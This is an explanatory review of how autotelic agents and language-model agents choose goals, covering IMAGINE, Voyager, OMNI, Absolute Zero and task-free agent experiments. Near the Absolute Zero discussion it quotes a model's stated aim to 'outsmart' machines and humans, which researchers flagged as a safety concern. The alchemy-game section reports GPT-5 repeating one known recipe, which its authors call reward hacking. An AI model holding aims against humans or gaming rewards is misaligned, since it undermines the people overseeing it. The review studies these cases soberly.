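Competence-based motivation cannot supply an agent's first goal, because its signal is undefined without one. Learning progress on a goal is the difference between two success rates, each an average of the goal-achievement function R_g over attempts at that goal. The program can't group attempts by goal without z_g or determine which ones succeeded without R_g. Prediction error can be computed without a goal, from only a prediction and an observation.

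Something other than progress in competence must therefore add goals to the goal space. Santucci and colleagues suggested in 2013 that knowledge-based signals might do this, but their experiment did not test the idea, because all eight reaching tasks were present from the start.

Having a goal isn't enough either, because a goal that the agent has never attempted has no success rate, and one that it has never achieved shows no progress. The first attempts must therefore come from another source, such as the even draws in the bandit rule or a preference for novelty. MAGELLAN reduces this need by estimating progress on an untried goal from similar ones, and latent progress reduces it by counting useful failures. Both methods still require a goal. A participant rules out recipes for a particular potion, so the failures are useful only once there is a potion to make.

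Competence-based motivation presupposes a standard of success, and that standard may start out almost empty. DIAYN meets this requirement even though its goals and its motivation develop together. Its skill labels and discriminator exist before training begins, so the pair (z_g, R_g) is complete from the first step but has no content yet.

The robot dog on the play mat is harder to classify. Oudeyer and colleagues described its motivation as progress in prediction, but Santucci and colleagues argue that the signal was competence-based. The robot predicted only the three events its sensors could detect, such as a bite, and a designer would choose outcomes of this kind as goals. If Santucci and colleagues are right, an agent can have competence-based motivation without committing to any goal. The more natural reading is that the signal was still knowledge-based, and that progress in predicting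 these outcomes happened to follow progress in producing them.

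## Goals proposed through language

An agent can use learning progress to choose among goals, but it needs another source for the goals themselves. Language can supply even goals that the agent has never achieved or observed, such as "put the ball on top of the lamp", because words keep their meanings in new combinations. Language also leaves out irrelevant detail. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of going to a garden. The goal is the same whatever the colour of the sky, whereas a stored image of the garden includes the sky.

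However, words can also combine into impossible goals, such as "put the lamp inside the ball". An agent that forms goals from words therefore needs a goal-achievement function that works for new sentences, and a way to avoid practicing impossible goals.

### Recombining a partner's descriptions

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, built an agent called IMAGINE that invents goals by swapping words. It controls a hand in a simulated flat world with three objects at a time, drawn from 32 types such as dogs, cacti, sofas and water. The hand can move, grasp things and make living things grow by bringing them supplies, which are food or water for animals and only water for plants. The agent starts with no goals and no language, and a second program acts as a caregiver.

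1. The agent picks a goal, such as "grasp red cat". The partner puts the necessary objects into the scene, along with some others.
2. The agent acts. Afterwards the partner describes what happened, for instance "you grasp red door", and the agent adds "grasp red door" to its goals.
3. A neural network learns to judge success. The partner's descriptions serve as examples of achieved goals, and any known goal that the partner didn't mention counts as not achieved.
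4. The agent compares the sentences it knows. If two of them differ by one word, it treats those two words as interchangeable. "Grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" make "grasp" and "grow" interchangeable, so "grasp green tree" gives rise to the new goal "grow green tree".
5. The agent practises known and imagined goals equally often and rewards itself according to the network from step 3.

The partner never mentioned some achievable goals, including all those about growing plants, so the researchers could test the agent on goals it had never heard. In new scenes, agents succeeded 95% of the time on goals the partner had described. On goals the partner had never mentioned, they succeeded 76% of the time if they imagined goals and 51% if they didn't, averaged over ten runs.

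The improvement comes from practising imagined goals, as the agent's behaviour with plants shows. Before the agent imagined any goals, it responded to "grow green tree" by bringing food or water equally often, as it would for an animal. But the achievement function, the network that detected success, gave a reward only when the tree grew, which required water. Once the agent had made "grow green tree" one of its own goals, it practised, collected these rewards and began to bring more water. Imagining the goal helped because the achievement function already generalized to the new sentence, while the policy did not.

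Two control experiments support this account. When Colas and colleagues replaced the imagined goals with random strings of known words, success on the unheard goals did not improve significantly. Imagination also made no difference to success (15% with it, 17% without) when the policy processed the whole scene at once instead of each object separately. Recombining words seems to help only if the agent divides the scene into parts that correspond to the parts of its sentences.

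Many of the goals IMAGINE formed were useless. It could form 136 new goals from the partner's sentences, of which 56 were achievable goals that the partner had withheld. Others were nonsense, such as "go left right", or impossible, such as "grow red lamp". The agents tried to grow furniture by bringing it supplies, which Colas and colleagues compare to a child trying to feed a doll. Nothing in the program steered the agents away from such goals, and the researchers suggest using learning progress to do this.

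The partner also arranged each scene to suit the chosen goal, so a goal about growing something always came with a supply. The agent's vocabulary came from the partner too. Because the partner never used the word "flower", the agent could not imagine any goals about flowers. However, agents that imagined goals and received descriptions only during the first tenth of training still did better on goals they had never heard than agents that had a partner throughout but imagined nothing. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) describes this as two uses of language, first to take over the partner's goals and then to generate goals that the partner never mentioned. The same paper notes that IMAGINE's sentences follow simple patterns, which is far from knowing a language.

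### Language models as a source of goals

A pretrained language model has learned from an enormous amount of human text, so it can propose far more varied goals than a word-swapping rule. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, used one (ChatGPT) in place of IMAGINE's partner. Their agent, LMA3, acts in a text-only kitchen with furniture, tools and ingredients, and has 25 steps per attempt. The language model does three jobs:

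- **It labels outcomes.** After each attempt it reads the record of what the agent did and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, with the step at which it achieved each. This is hindsight relabelling in words.
- **It proposes goals.** It receives the previous record and up to 60 goals that the agent has already reached. It then suggests a more ambitious goal and breaks it down into two to four of the known ones.
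- **It judges success.** It reads the record again and decides which goals the agent met.

For the first 4,000 attempts, the agent only draws at random from goals that the model has labelled, so that it learns simple things before it combines them. Because the judge reads the whole record, a goal can concern a sequence of events that a stored image could not express, such as taking an onion to the counter after opening and closing the dishwasher.

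Colas and colleagues report that LMA3 learned a large variety of skills without any hand-written goals or reward functions. But the kitchen was the same at the start of every attempt, and the agent learned by a simple evolutionary method, so the experiment was more about producing goals than mastering them. It also relied on one language model both to describe the agent's achievements and to check them, so nothing outside the model would correct it if it misinterpreted a record.

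Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang's group published in 2023, used GPT-4 to propose goals in the video game *Minecraft*. GPT-4 received a description of the player's surroundings and possessions, lists of completed and failed tasks, and an instruction to discover as many diverse things as possible. It proposed the next task, wrote a program to carry it out and checked the result. Voyager saved the programs that worked in a library for later use. It found 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents. It found 93% fewer when the researchers replaced GPT-4's sequence of tasks with a random one, and 73% fewer when they removed the check on success. The 93% drop is hard to interpret because a random sequence contains many tasks that the player doesn't yet have the tools for. It shows that GPT-4 put tasks in a workable order, but not that it chose good tasks.

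OMNI, published in the same year by Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune, addressed taste directly. It starts from a weakness of learning progress. If the robot arm could choose among a thousand marks on the table, each a centimetre from the next, it might make real progress on one mark after another and never try the lamp. OMNI therefore measures learning progress to find tasks the agent can currently learn, and uses a language model to judge which of them are interesting, given those the agent already does well. The researchers argued that a hand-written formula for interest tends to fail once an agent optimises it, whereas a language model has learned a sense of what is interesting from what people choose to write about. In their experiments, many of the available tasks were dull variations on others, and OMNI did better than both random choice and learning progress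 alone.

OMNI chose mostly from tasks that its designers had listed. Its successor, OMNI-EPIC (2024), uses a language model to invent tasks. The model is given an archive of earlier tasks, describes a new one and writes the code for a simulated world in which to practise it, including the test for success. In a further query, the model judges whether the task is interestingly different from similar ones in the archive. An agent then trains on it by reinforcement learning, and the result goes into the archive. The language model also estimates from the archive what the agent is ready to learn, which replaces OMNI's measurement of learning progress.

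### Models that train on their own tasks

In these systems the language model helped another learner or, in Voyager's case, did not change. Since 2025 researchers have also trained language models on tasks that the models generate for themselves, partly because good training tasks are expensive for people to write.

In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) had one model, Llama-3.1-8B, play two roles. As challenger, it tries out the tools in an environment, such as the order database of an online shop, and then writes a task. As executor, it attempts the tasks and trains on its successful attempts. Each task has four parts: an instruction, code that checks for success, an example solution and three examples of failure. A program keeps the task only if the example solution passes the check and the failures don't. Only 5.2% of the tasks met this requirement.

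After training on 800 such tasks, the executor's average success rate on existing tests in four environments rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. Much of the gain came from web browsing, where success rose from 16.2% to 44.9%. In airline bookings it rose only from 2.5% to 4.2%. PAE, the main method compared, also trains a model on its own tasks, but its proposer doesn't explore first, and the model judges its own success without code. Its average success rate was 12.9%, only slightly above the 12.0% without training.

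PAE's result suggests that inventing tasks is easier than getting a reliable R_g. One of the researchers inspected 50 attempts for each version of the method. The full set of checks eliminated false successes, but many tasks were still impossible because their instructions left out necessary details, such as which order to return in a request to return "one of my latest orders".

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, also trained the proposer. Their model writes short Python programs, and a Python interpreter runs them to check that they work and to get the right answers. Each task hides either the program, its input or its output, and the model must work out the missing part. The researchers supplied only one example at the start, a program that returns its input unchanged.

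The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds over several attempts. If C is the share of successes, then

r = 0 if C is 0 or 1, and r = 1 − C otherwise

If the solver succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts, C is 0.25 and the proposer earns 0.75. The older difficulty rule, C·(1 − C), agrees at the two extremes but ranks the tasks in between differently:

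| Successes in 8 attempts | Absolute Zero | C·(1 − C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of moderate difficulty receive the highest reward, but their formula gives the highest reward when the solver succeeds only once in eight attempts. In practice the best difficulty is closer to moderate, because a task that hard often gets no successes and therefore no reward. If the solver's true chance of success is p, the average reward over eight attempts is 1 − p − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 0.26. The proposer therefore does best with tasks that the solver gets right about once in four attempts, compared with once in two under the older rule.

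Zhao and colleagues describe the aim as maximising learning progress, but the reward measures only the present success rate. The reward resembles the progress rule (1 − C)·ALP, with ALP replaced by a yes-or-no test of whether the solver ever succeeds. A solver can pass this test by luck, so the robot arm's goal of matching the noise screen, which succeeds by chance a quarter of the time, would earn almost the highest possible average reward forever.

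Absolute Zero guards against this by running each program twice and rejecting it if the outputs differ. That removes most random programs, but a deterministic program can still scramble its input so thoroughly that the solver can only guess among four possible outputs. Such a task would give the proposer as much reward as the noise screen, and the solver would learn just as little from it.

The solver nevertheless improved considerably. Zhao and colleagues averaged scores on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks, none of which they used for training. Absolute Zero raised the score of a coding model with 7 billion parameters from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on curated problems scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 of them. However, it started from a general model, which Absolute Zero raised only to 46.8. Among models that started from the coding version, the best one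 trained on curated problems scored 44.3. Self-set tasks were thus competitive with curated ones, but the claim that Absolute Zero beat every model trained on curated problems depends on the choice of starting model. Larger models gained more, with an increase of 13.2 points at 14 billion parameters compared with 5.7 at 3 billion.

Later work has varied both the reward and how answers are checked. R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang's group released in August 2025, treats the solver's most common answer as correct instead of using a Python interpreter. The proposer's reward again peaks at 0.5, when half of the solver's answers match the most common one. This achievement function is weaker because the most common answer can be wrong, and in the group's experiments it was wrong more often as the questions got harder.

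### What takes the place of intrinsic motivation

These systems differ in what makes them prefer one goal to another:

| System | Source of goals | What favours a goal | What judges success |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMAGINE | A partner's sentences, recombined | Nothing (random draws) | A learned network |
| LMA3 | A language model | The model's suggestion, after a phase of random draws | The same language model |
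| Voyager | GPT-4 | GPT-4's sense of what is new and feasible | GPT-4 |
| OMNI | Mostly a designer's list | Learning progress and a language model's sense of interest | Tests supplied with the tasks |
| OMNI-EPIC | A language model | The model's sense of what is interesting and learnable | Code written by the model |
| Self-Challenging agents | A language model that has explored the tools | Nothing beyond a check that the task is valid | Code written by the model |
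| Absolute Zero | A language model | A reward for tasks the solver sometimes fails | A Python interpreter |

Absolute Zero still has intrinsic motivation in the ordinary sense. It is competence-based, because the proposer's reward depends on how well the agent achieves its own goals. OMNI and MAGELLAN still use learning progress, which MAGELLAN estimates from the wording of a goal. Voyager and OMNI-EPIC compute no such measure and instead select goals using a preference that the language model learned from human text.

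Whether that preference counts as intrinsic motivation depends on the definition. Oudeyer and Kaplan required a signal that compares pieces of information regardless of what they mean. A language model's preference doesn't meet this requirement, because the model ranks building a shelter above digging a fourth identical hole based on what shelters and holes are. The preference could qualify under Baldassarre's functional definition, since it leads the agent to skills that may be useful later. But unlike a learning-progress signal, which falls when the agent stops improving, it changes only if the prompt includes the agent's record, as in Voyager and OMNI-EPIC.

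Researchers have tested removing each ingredient, though rarely in the same system. OMNI did worse when it chose tasks by learning progress alone, so judging which tasks were interesting helped in a setting with many near-duplicates. In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues instead removed the learning signal by prompting the current model for tasks without training it as a proposer. The general 7-billion-parameter model, which started at 39.8, then scored 45.4 instead of 46.8, so about four fifths of the improvement remained without any reward for choosing suitable tasks. The 1.4-point difference is small on these benchmarks, some of which have so few problems that one more correct answer moves the overall average by about 0.3. Zhao and colleagues conclude that training the proposer may not be the most critical part.

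They also tried adding rewards resembling classic intrinsic motivation. One rewarded programs that differed from earlier examples, and another rewarded inputs and outputs the solver had rarely encountered. Neither made a significant difference. Showing the proposer some of its own earlier tasks and asking for something different mattered more. Without those examples, the score fell to 43.8.

The untrained proposer had a detailed prompt that asked for creative programs requiring "deep algorithmic reasoning" and suggested trees, graphs and dynamic programming. The prompt and pretraining together gave it a sense of suitable difficulty. Because the experiment removed neither, it does not show that language models can choose good goals without a learning signal. The opposite test would give a proposer the reward but no human taste. This is hard to run because a model with no pretraining could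 not write a working program. IMAGINE's random sentences are perhaps the closest equivalent, and they did not improve performance on unheard goals.

### Are the goals borrowed?

One objection is that a language model only repeats goals that people have written down, rather than forming its own. Absolute Zero's tasks give this some support. They include manipulating strings, finding stretches of a list that add up to a target and computing a triangle's area with Heron's formula, all of which are familiar from programming courses. The proposer started with a single trivial program, but it had already been trained on text about programming exercises. "Zero data" refers only to the tasks used in this later stage of training.

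Borrowed text also contains phrases that sound like goals. While planning a puzzle, a Llama model trained with Absolute Zero wrote that its aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues flagged this as a safety concern and called for oversight of such systems. The sentence is weak evidence that the model had such a goal, because the model was responding to a prompt for a program whose output was hard to predict, and no achievement function was attached to the sentence. Training rewarded the puzzle according to how often the solver failed, regardless of what the model had written about humans.

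Colas and colleagues answer the objection by pointing out that people borrow their goals too. Children learn from others to clap in encouragement, play the piano and want to finish college. On this view, an agent that learned in isolation would be unlikely to arrive at goals people care about, and a language model is a crude substitute for the culture in which a child grows up. Teodorescu and colleagues likewise describe a pretrained model as a store of a culture's accumulated common sense.

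The reply succeeds against the strong form of the objection, because few people would have goals of their own if borrowing a goal's content meant that the goal wasn't one's own. It also fits the formal definition of a goal, which places no condition on where z_g came from. But the comparison with children holds only in part. A child who takes up the piano finds out whether it is enjoyable and whether practice helps, and may give it up for football. LMA3 has no signal that would make it drop a goal in this way, and IMAGINE will keep pursuing impossible goals, such as growing lamps, for as long as it runs.

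Absolute Zero is closer to the child in this respect, although its goals are narrower. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's results, which therefore influence the tasks the model sets next. The programs became more complex and more varied during training, although the model received no direct reward for complexity or variety. When the researchers filled the initial store of examples with human-written programming exercises from LeetCode, the model did better on coding at first but levelled off at about the same score as without them, and it ended up worse at mathematics. The model's own tasks were at least as useful to it as tasks taken directly from people.

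An agent's own experience can therefore reshape goals built from outside sources, provided that whatever proposes the goals receives some signal about the agent's successes and failures. In all of these systems, the designer still sets up that connection and instructs the model to propose goals. How a model behaves without a task or a training signal is a separate question.

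## What language-model agents do without a task

Designers normally give a language-model agent a task, even if it is only to propose goals. Since 2025, several researchers have omitted the task or made it very vague. In most of their experiments, a program repeatedly calls the model, runs the commands it writes and returns the results as text. The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, stay fixed. No part of the system computes novelty, surprise or learning progress while the agent acts, and the agent receives no reward. The agents still announce goals and pursue them, sometimes for hours.

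A language-model agent without a task may act as it does because the prompt supplies a motive, for instance by describing the agent as curious. Alternatively, training may have left the model with stable preferences that show when it has no task. Or the model may have no preference among goals and merely continue a familiar kind of text, such as an explorer's diary.

### Thirteen agents on an island

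Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, put thirteen agents on separate copies of a simulated island for thirty hours each. Each agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, running the language model Claude Opus 4.7. It controlled a body with six text commands (move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw) and perceived the island as a list of positions, shapes and colours. The island had twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of different heights, the tallest called the Spire. When the rock landed hard enough, new cubes appeared.

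The instructions mentioned no task. The system prompt, a standing text that the model receives before anything else, named the agent Eko and called it a being living in its world. A separate file, SOUL.md, described Eko as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Each session opened with the word "Begin". Whenever the agent stopped, the program prompted it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour the program cleared the conversation and restored the island to its original state, so only the agent's own files remained, including a log of events and a file of knowledge and techniques.

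Eight of the thirteen agents reached the top of the Spire, and four built towers at least ten blocks high. Agent 9 spelled "EKO" in cubes, used the ring as a basketball hoop, bowled the rock at ten cubes arranged as pins and later laid out constellations on the ground. Some agents also rested. When repeatedly asked to continue after finishing a spiral galaxy, agent 9 replied with a single full stop.

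Many of these activities fit the definition of a goal quite well. Agent 1 surrounded a monument with eight cubes and set out to hop around the whole ring without touching the ground. It described the outcome and a condition for success in advance, then acted on them. Agent 10 corrected its own goal-achievement function. It had recorded a "marathon" of fifty juggling cycles, but when it checked the times, it found them too short for genuine catches, so it cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. This is one episode picked from 390 hours of activity, so it shows that such corrections are possible but is little evidence of how often they happen.

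In each of 25 consecutive sessions, Agent 12 drew a figure on the ground, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat. It chose each one by reading the list of figures it had already drawn and picking a shape that was missing. This resembles the novelty rule for choosing goals, although no program kept count.

### What the agents learned

Cloos and colleagues then tested whether the thirty hours had taught the agents anything. They gave each of the thirteen agents, and thirteen new ones without memories, one hour on a fresh island for each of four assigned goals:

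| Assigned goal | After 30 hours on the island | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
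| Build the tallest single tower | Similar scores, but two agents reached only four blocks | Every agent built higher than four blocks |

Since both groups used the same model with the same weights, the difference had to come from the files. The researchers confirmed this by erasing pieces of knowledge from three agents' files and repeating each test five times. Agent 2 knew how to make new cubes by throwing the rock. Without those notes, its average fell from six towers to two, which is all the original twelve cubes allow, and its other scores did not change. Without its notes on throwing blocks in mid-jump, Agent 1 needed 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire, but it put more objects there in the other test, probably because it went back to carrying them up.

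The mid-jump throw works because a thrown block inherits the speed of the agent's body. Six agents discovered this, and the researchers had not known their simulator allowed it. Another language model, GPT-5.5, had added the rule when it wrote the island's code.

The files could also preserve mistakes. Agent 7 had noted that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them, and it built a taller tower after the researchers erased this note. Agent 12 recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, although the other agents climbed by jumping, and it never got onto a platform. This false note may have put goals that required climbing out of agent 12's reach in practice, which would help explain why it spent so much time drawing on the ground.

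These tests show that the agents learned from what they did, but not that they learned more by choosing their own goals than they would have from assigned ones. Testing that would have required a third group that spent thirty hours on tasks set by the researchers.

### Removing the curious personality

The file describing Eko as curious and easily bored looks like a motive written in plain English, so Cloos and colleagues ran five more Claude agents for thirty hours without it. They also removed the name and the talk of being alive, cutting the system prompt down to the location of the agent's files, the fact that these would persist, and a command for fetching the description of the controls. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities these agents took up.

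Of these experiments, this one comes closest to removing the motivation, and it counts against the simplest form of the prompt explanation. Opus 4.7 evidently finds varied things to do without a description of itself as curious. However, several other sources of motivation remained, which weakens the result.

The request to continue probably matters most, because the model often ended its turn as if it had finished. The researchers changed no other settings, so the program presumably still sent this request. In earlier trials without hourly resets, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The motive to keep acting therefore came at least partly from the program.

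The memory files also stayed, and their headings could influence what the model did. The knowledge file began with a template for recording techniques, verified facts and hypotheses, including what evidence would confirm or refute each hypothesis. This template was a fairly strong hint that the model should run experiments. Claude Code's standard instructions also remained in place.

The measure also has limits. Cloos and colleagues had a language model check the agents' records for a fixed list of activities, such as bowling, drawing and reaching the Spire, which they had drawn up by watching recorded runs. An agent that bowled once gets the same mark for bowling as one that bowled for ten hours. The agents without the personality file could have set easier goals, given up sooner or rested more without changing the count much. With only five runs, a moderate difference in range could also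 have gone unnoticed.

Even with a completely empty prompt, Opus 4.7 would still have everything that training put into its weights. The empty prompt therefore would not remove its motivation in the way that deleting a curiosity reward removes the robot arm's reason to prefer the lever to the noise screen.

A comparison with other models suggests that those weights shape the behavior. The researchers gave the full prompt, including the personality file, to five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI. Both groups took up far fewer activities than the Opus 4.7 agents. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and no Kimi agent reported making a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files. Giving these models a curious personality was not enough to make them behave like Opus 4.7. But each model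 ran inside its own company's programming assistant, so some of the difference may come from that software.

### Models with different habits

An earlier experiment suggests that models differ in the kind of goal they choose as well as in how much they do. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the model wrote a note to itself, which it received at the start of the next. It could store memories and message a human operator, but it had no world to act in. The system prompt described it as a "task-free agent designed for continuous exploration" that could do what it wanted.

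Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In some runs the agent treated its freedom as a project to manage and produced designs, programs or research. In others it ran experiments on its own behaviour. In the rest it turned to philosophy, mostly about its own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
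| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one run, OpenAI's o3 began with ant colonies and had the idea of a "negative pheromone" that would steer a search algorithm away from bad routes. It worked out some of the mathematics, wrote a program to test the idea and found four bugs by reading the code. It couldn't run the program, so it had no external check on whether the project had succeeded. A Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. It read its memory instead, declared the prediction false and designed a new experiment. An Opus agent began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether an object is still the same one after all its parts have been replaced, and moved on to Gödel's theorems and theories of consciousness.

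All six models had the same system prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain why they behaved so differently. But three runs per model are few, and Szeider set the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the model's choice of words, between 0 and 0.2. Such low settings make repeated runs more alike, so they may account for some of the consistency. (Grok 4 varied the most even though its temperature was 0.)

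The operator may also have widened the differences. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 sent about eight messages per run, compared with 2.3 for GPT-5 and 0.7 for o3, and the operator's replies influenced what followed. The operator told the Gemini agent that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent investigates whatever interests it. When the operator questioned the Opus agent's use of Gödel, the agent moved from philosophical analogies to scientific theories. Every agent also learned from the prompt that it existed in cycles. With no objects to manipulate, each agent had few subjects readily available, and its own unusual existence was one of them.

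Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and differences between the models, and makes no claim that they show self-awareness.

### An agent that needed prompting

A much smaller model behaved less independently. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes an agent built from Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters. At the start of each run, the agent proposed its own task unless a user gave it one. It then wrote code to carry out the task and could save notes in a file for later runs. It could also list, read and write the other files in its folder, including its own source code.

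The agent followed detailed instructions reliably. When Nachkov and colleagues asked it to find a program that modelled an agent and predict that program's next user query, it located the right file and read the answer from a list. It failed at vague tasks, often because it gave up early or explored too little. It also didn't connect the code it was reading with itself. It could answer questions about "the agent" in the files, but not the same questions when they were phrased with "you".

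The agent solved the tasks it set itself very well but chose them poorly. It didn't explore the folder unless the system prompt encouraged it to, and even then it often got stuck rereading the same files. It sometimes finished a task without recording it and then proposed the same task in the next run. Its tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to write down each task along with what it had done and the outcome. Like agent 12 on the island, it needed a written record to avoid repeating itself.

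Over several runs without human supervision, the agent decided to write a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter and programs that check for leap years, prime numbers and palindromes. These are all standard programming exercises, and Nachkov and colleagues conclude that the agent's tasks followed the statistical patterns of its training data. They give no counts, and a larger model may behave differently from this small one. Still, the prompt explanation and the familiar-text explanation both fit this agent's behavior better than a lasting preference does.

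### Six potions and little variety

It is hard to tell whether an agent's choices are unusual in an open-ended setting, because there is no standard to compare them with. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) used the alchemy game in which 175 people had chosen freely among six potions. Five models each played a text version 50 times. One of them, Centaur, had received extra training on data from psychology experiments. The prompt explained the rules, listed the results of all earlier trials and asked which potion the model would like to create.

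Players completed twelve practice trials with assigned potions, then made their free choices, and then took a surprise test of all the recipes. Neither the people nor the models received a reward for learning recipes. The table gives average results, including entropy, which measures how evenly a player spread the free choices. Entropy is 0 if the player always chooses the same potion and ln 6 ≈ 1.79 if the player chooses all six equally often.

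| Player | Correct during free choice | Correct in surprise test | Repeated the previous goal | Entropy of goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

GPT-5 typically scored high during free choice by finding a single recipe and making that potion repeatedly. In its median run, it was right almost every time during free choice but then got only 17% of the test correct, or one potion in six. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model exploits a known solution to get positive feedback. That label is debatable because the prompt described a game about creating potions, and repeating a recipe that works is a sensible way to create them. Still,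 the behaviour shows that GPT-5 had little inclination to learn new recipes for their own sake.

In all 50 of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first potion on the list most often, although its median success rate was zero. Gemini came closest to people, but its runs varied far less than people's did. Its test scores had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, compared with 32 for people.

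Asking the models to reason step by step before answering had mixed effects. Gemini's entropy rose to 1.70, about the same as people's. Qwen3's entropy rose from 0.20 to 0.73 and its test score doubled to 38%, but both remained well below the human averages. The models had mostly answered without much reasoning before this, so their lack of variety may partly reflect quick answers. But GPT-5 became even more repetitive when asked to reason, with an entropy of 0.04, although its test score improved to 32%.

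Giving the models a persona did even less to make them behave like people. When the prompt described the player as a university student taking part in a psychology study for course credit, GPT-5 and Qwen3 hardly changed, and Gemini became less human-like. It went through all six potions in a regular cycle about ten times per run, compared with about twice for people and 1.6 times for Gemini without the persona. The general pattern also held when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or invented words. A newer model, GPT-5.4, did not behave more like people either when it played the original game through a website.

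Molinaro and colleagues also tested commitment, using a game in which the player fills a net with one kind of sea animal and loses all progress by switching to another. People tend to stay with their choice after it has stopped being the best one. Gemini and Qwen3 persisted about as much as people did, GPT-5 persisted more, and Centaur switched too readily. Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its first choice in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those. An agent can evidently hold firmly to a goal without any sign that it values the goal more than the alternatives. It may just be repeating the choice it finds in the record of earlier trials.

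### Reported motivation and actual choices

If models have preferences, their reports might reveal them. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The ratings were fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 between two rounds.

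The ratings also predicted which tasks the models chose. In separate sessions, the researchers gave each model pairs of tasks, without showing it its earlier ratings, and asked it to choose one from each pair and do it. The larger the difference in ratings, the more likely the model was to choose the higher-rated task. When a model made the same choice twice, the chosen task had a rating about 12 points higher on average. Reports of motivation also correlated with the quality of the finished work, as judged by another language model, with coefficients between 0.33 and 0.41. Squaring these figures shows that the reports account for about 11% to 17% of the variation in quality.

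Reported motivation therefore contains information about behaviour, but it is less clear that the reports measure motivation. The category of a task alone explained 68% of the variation in ratings. Models gave low ratings to tasks such as counting to a billion, which they would also do badly because it is impractical. Their ratings reflected both how capable they felt and how interesting they found a task, so a model could predict its own performance by recognising what it is good at.

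Some of the models' motivation ratings look more like descriptions of people than of the models themselves. The models gave high ratings for volunteering at an animal shelter, which they cannot do without a body. Human participants guessed that people would be keen to do this and that language models would not. Nahum and colleagues make no claim about the models' internal states and leave open which stage of training the pattern comes from.

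They also showed that a prompt can easily change a model's choices. When they added a sentence saying that a task was probably too difficult and that there was no point in trying hard, models rated the task lower, avoided it and put less effort into it. Promises of money or threats of punishment made models choose a task more often, but prompts meant to motivate them had uneven effects on the quality of their work. The discouraging sentence is close to an instruction to try less hard, so a model could be obeying it without having lost any motivation.

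### Prompt, preference or familiar text

The prompt clearly affects what an agent does. Qwen3-4B explored its folder only with encouragement, and a single sentence could turn the older models away from a task. But removing Eko's personality file had no clear effect, and the island prompt and Szeider's prompt each produced very different behaviour in different models. The evidence fits the view that the prompt and the program around it give the agent an opportunity to set goals and keep it going, while the trained model determines most of what the goals are about.

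Training may have given these models stable preferences, or only tendencies that depend on the setting. The consistency of GPT-5, o3 and Opus 4.1 across runs suggests stable preferences, as does the match between ratings and choices in separate sessions. But a stable preference should also carry over from one setting to another, and the evidence for that is weaker. Sonnet 4.5 chose the same potion almost every time in the game, where it only had to give a number. During ten hours on the island, where it had tools, memory files, a personality and room to think, Cloos and colleagues found self-made rules, variation and make-believe in its behaviour, though less than in that of Opus 4.7. Its taste for variety therefore depends too heavily on the setting to count as much of a stable preference.

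Molinaro and colleagues used ten versions of the game, which placed the potions in different orders. Sonnet 4.5 favoured whichever potion came first, so its choice depended on the layout of the text, not the outcome. Its behaviour was consistent but didn't reflect a preference for any particular goal. Consistent behaviour in the other experiments could also come from something in the prompt, such as the references to cycles in Szeider's. None of those experiments kept the available activities the same while changing the wording in a way that would settle this.

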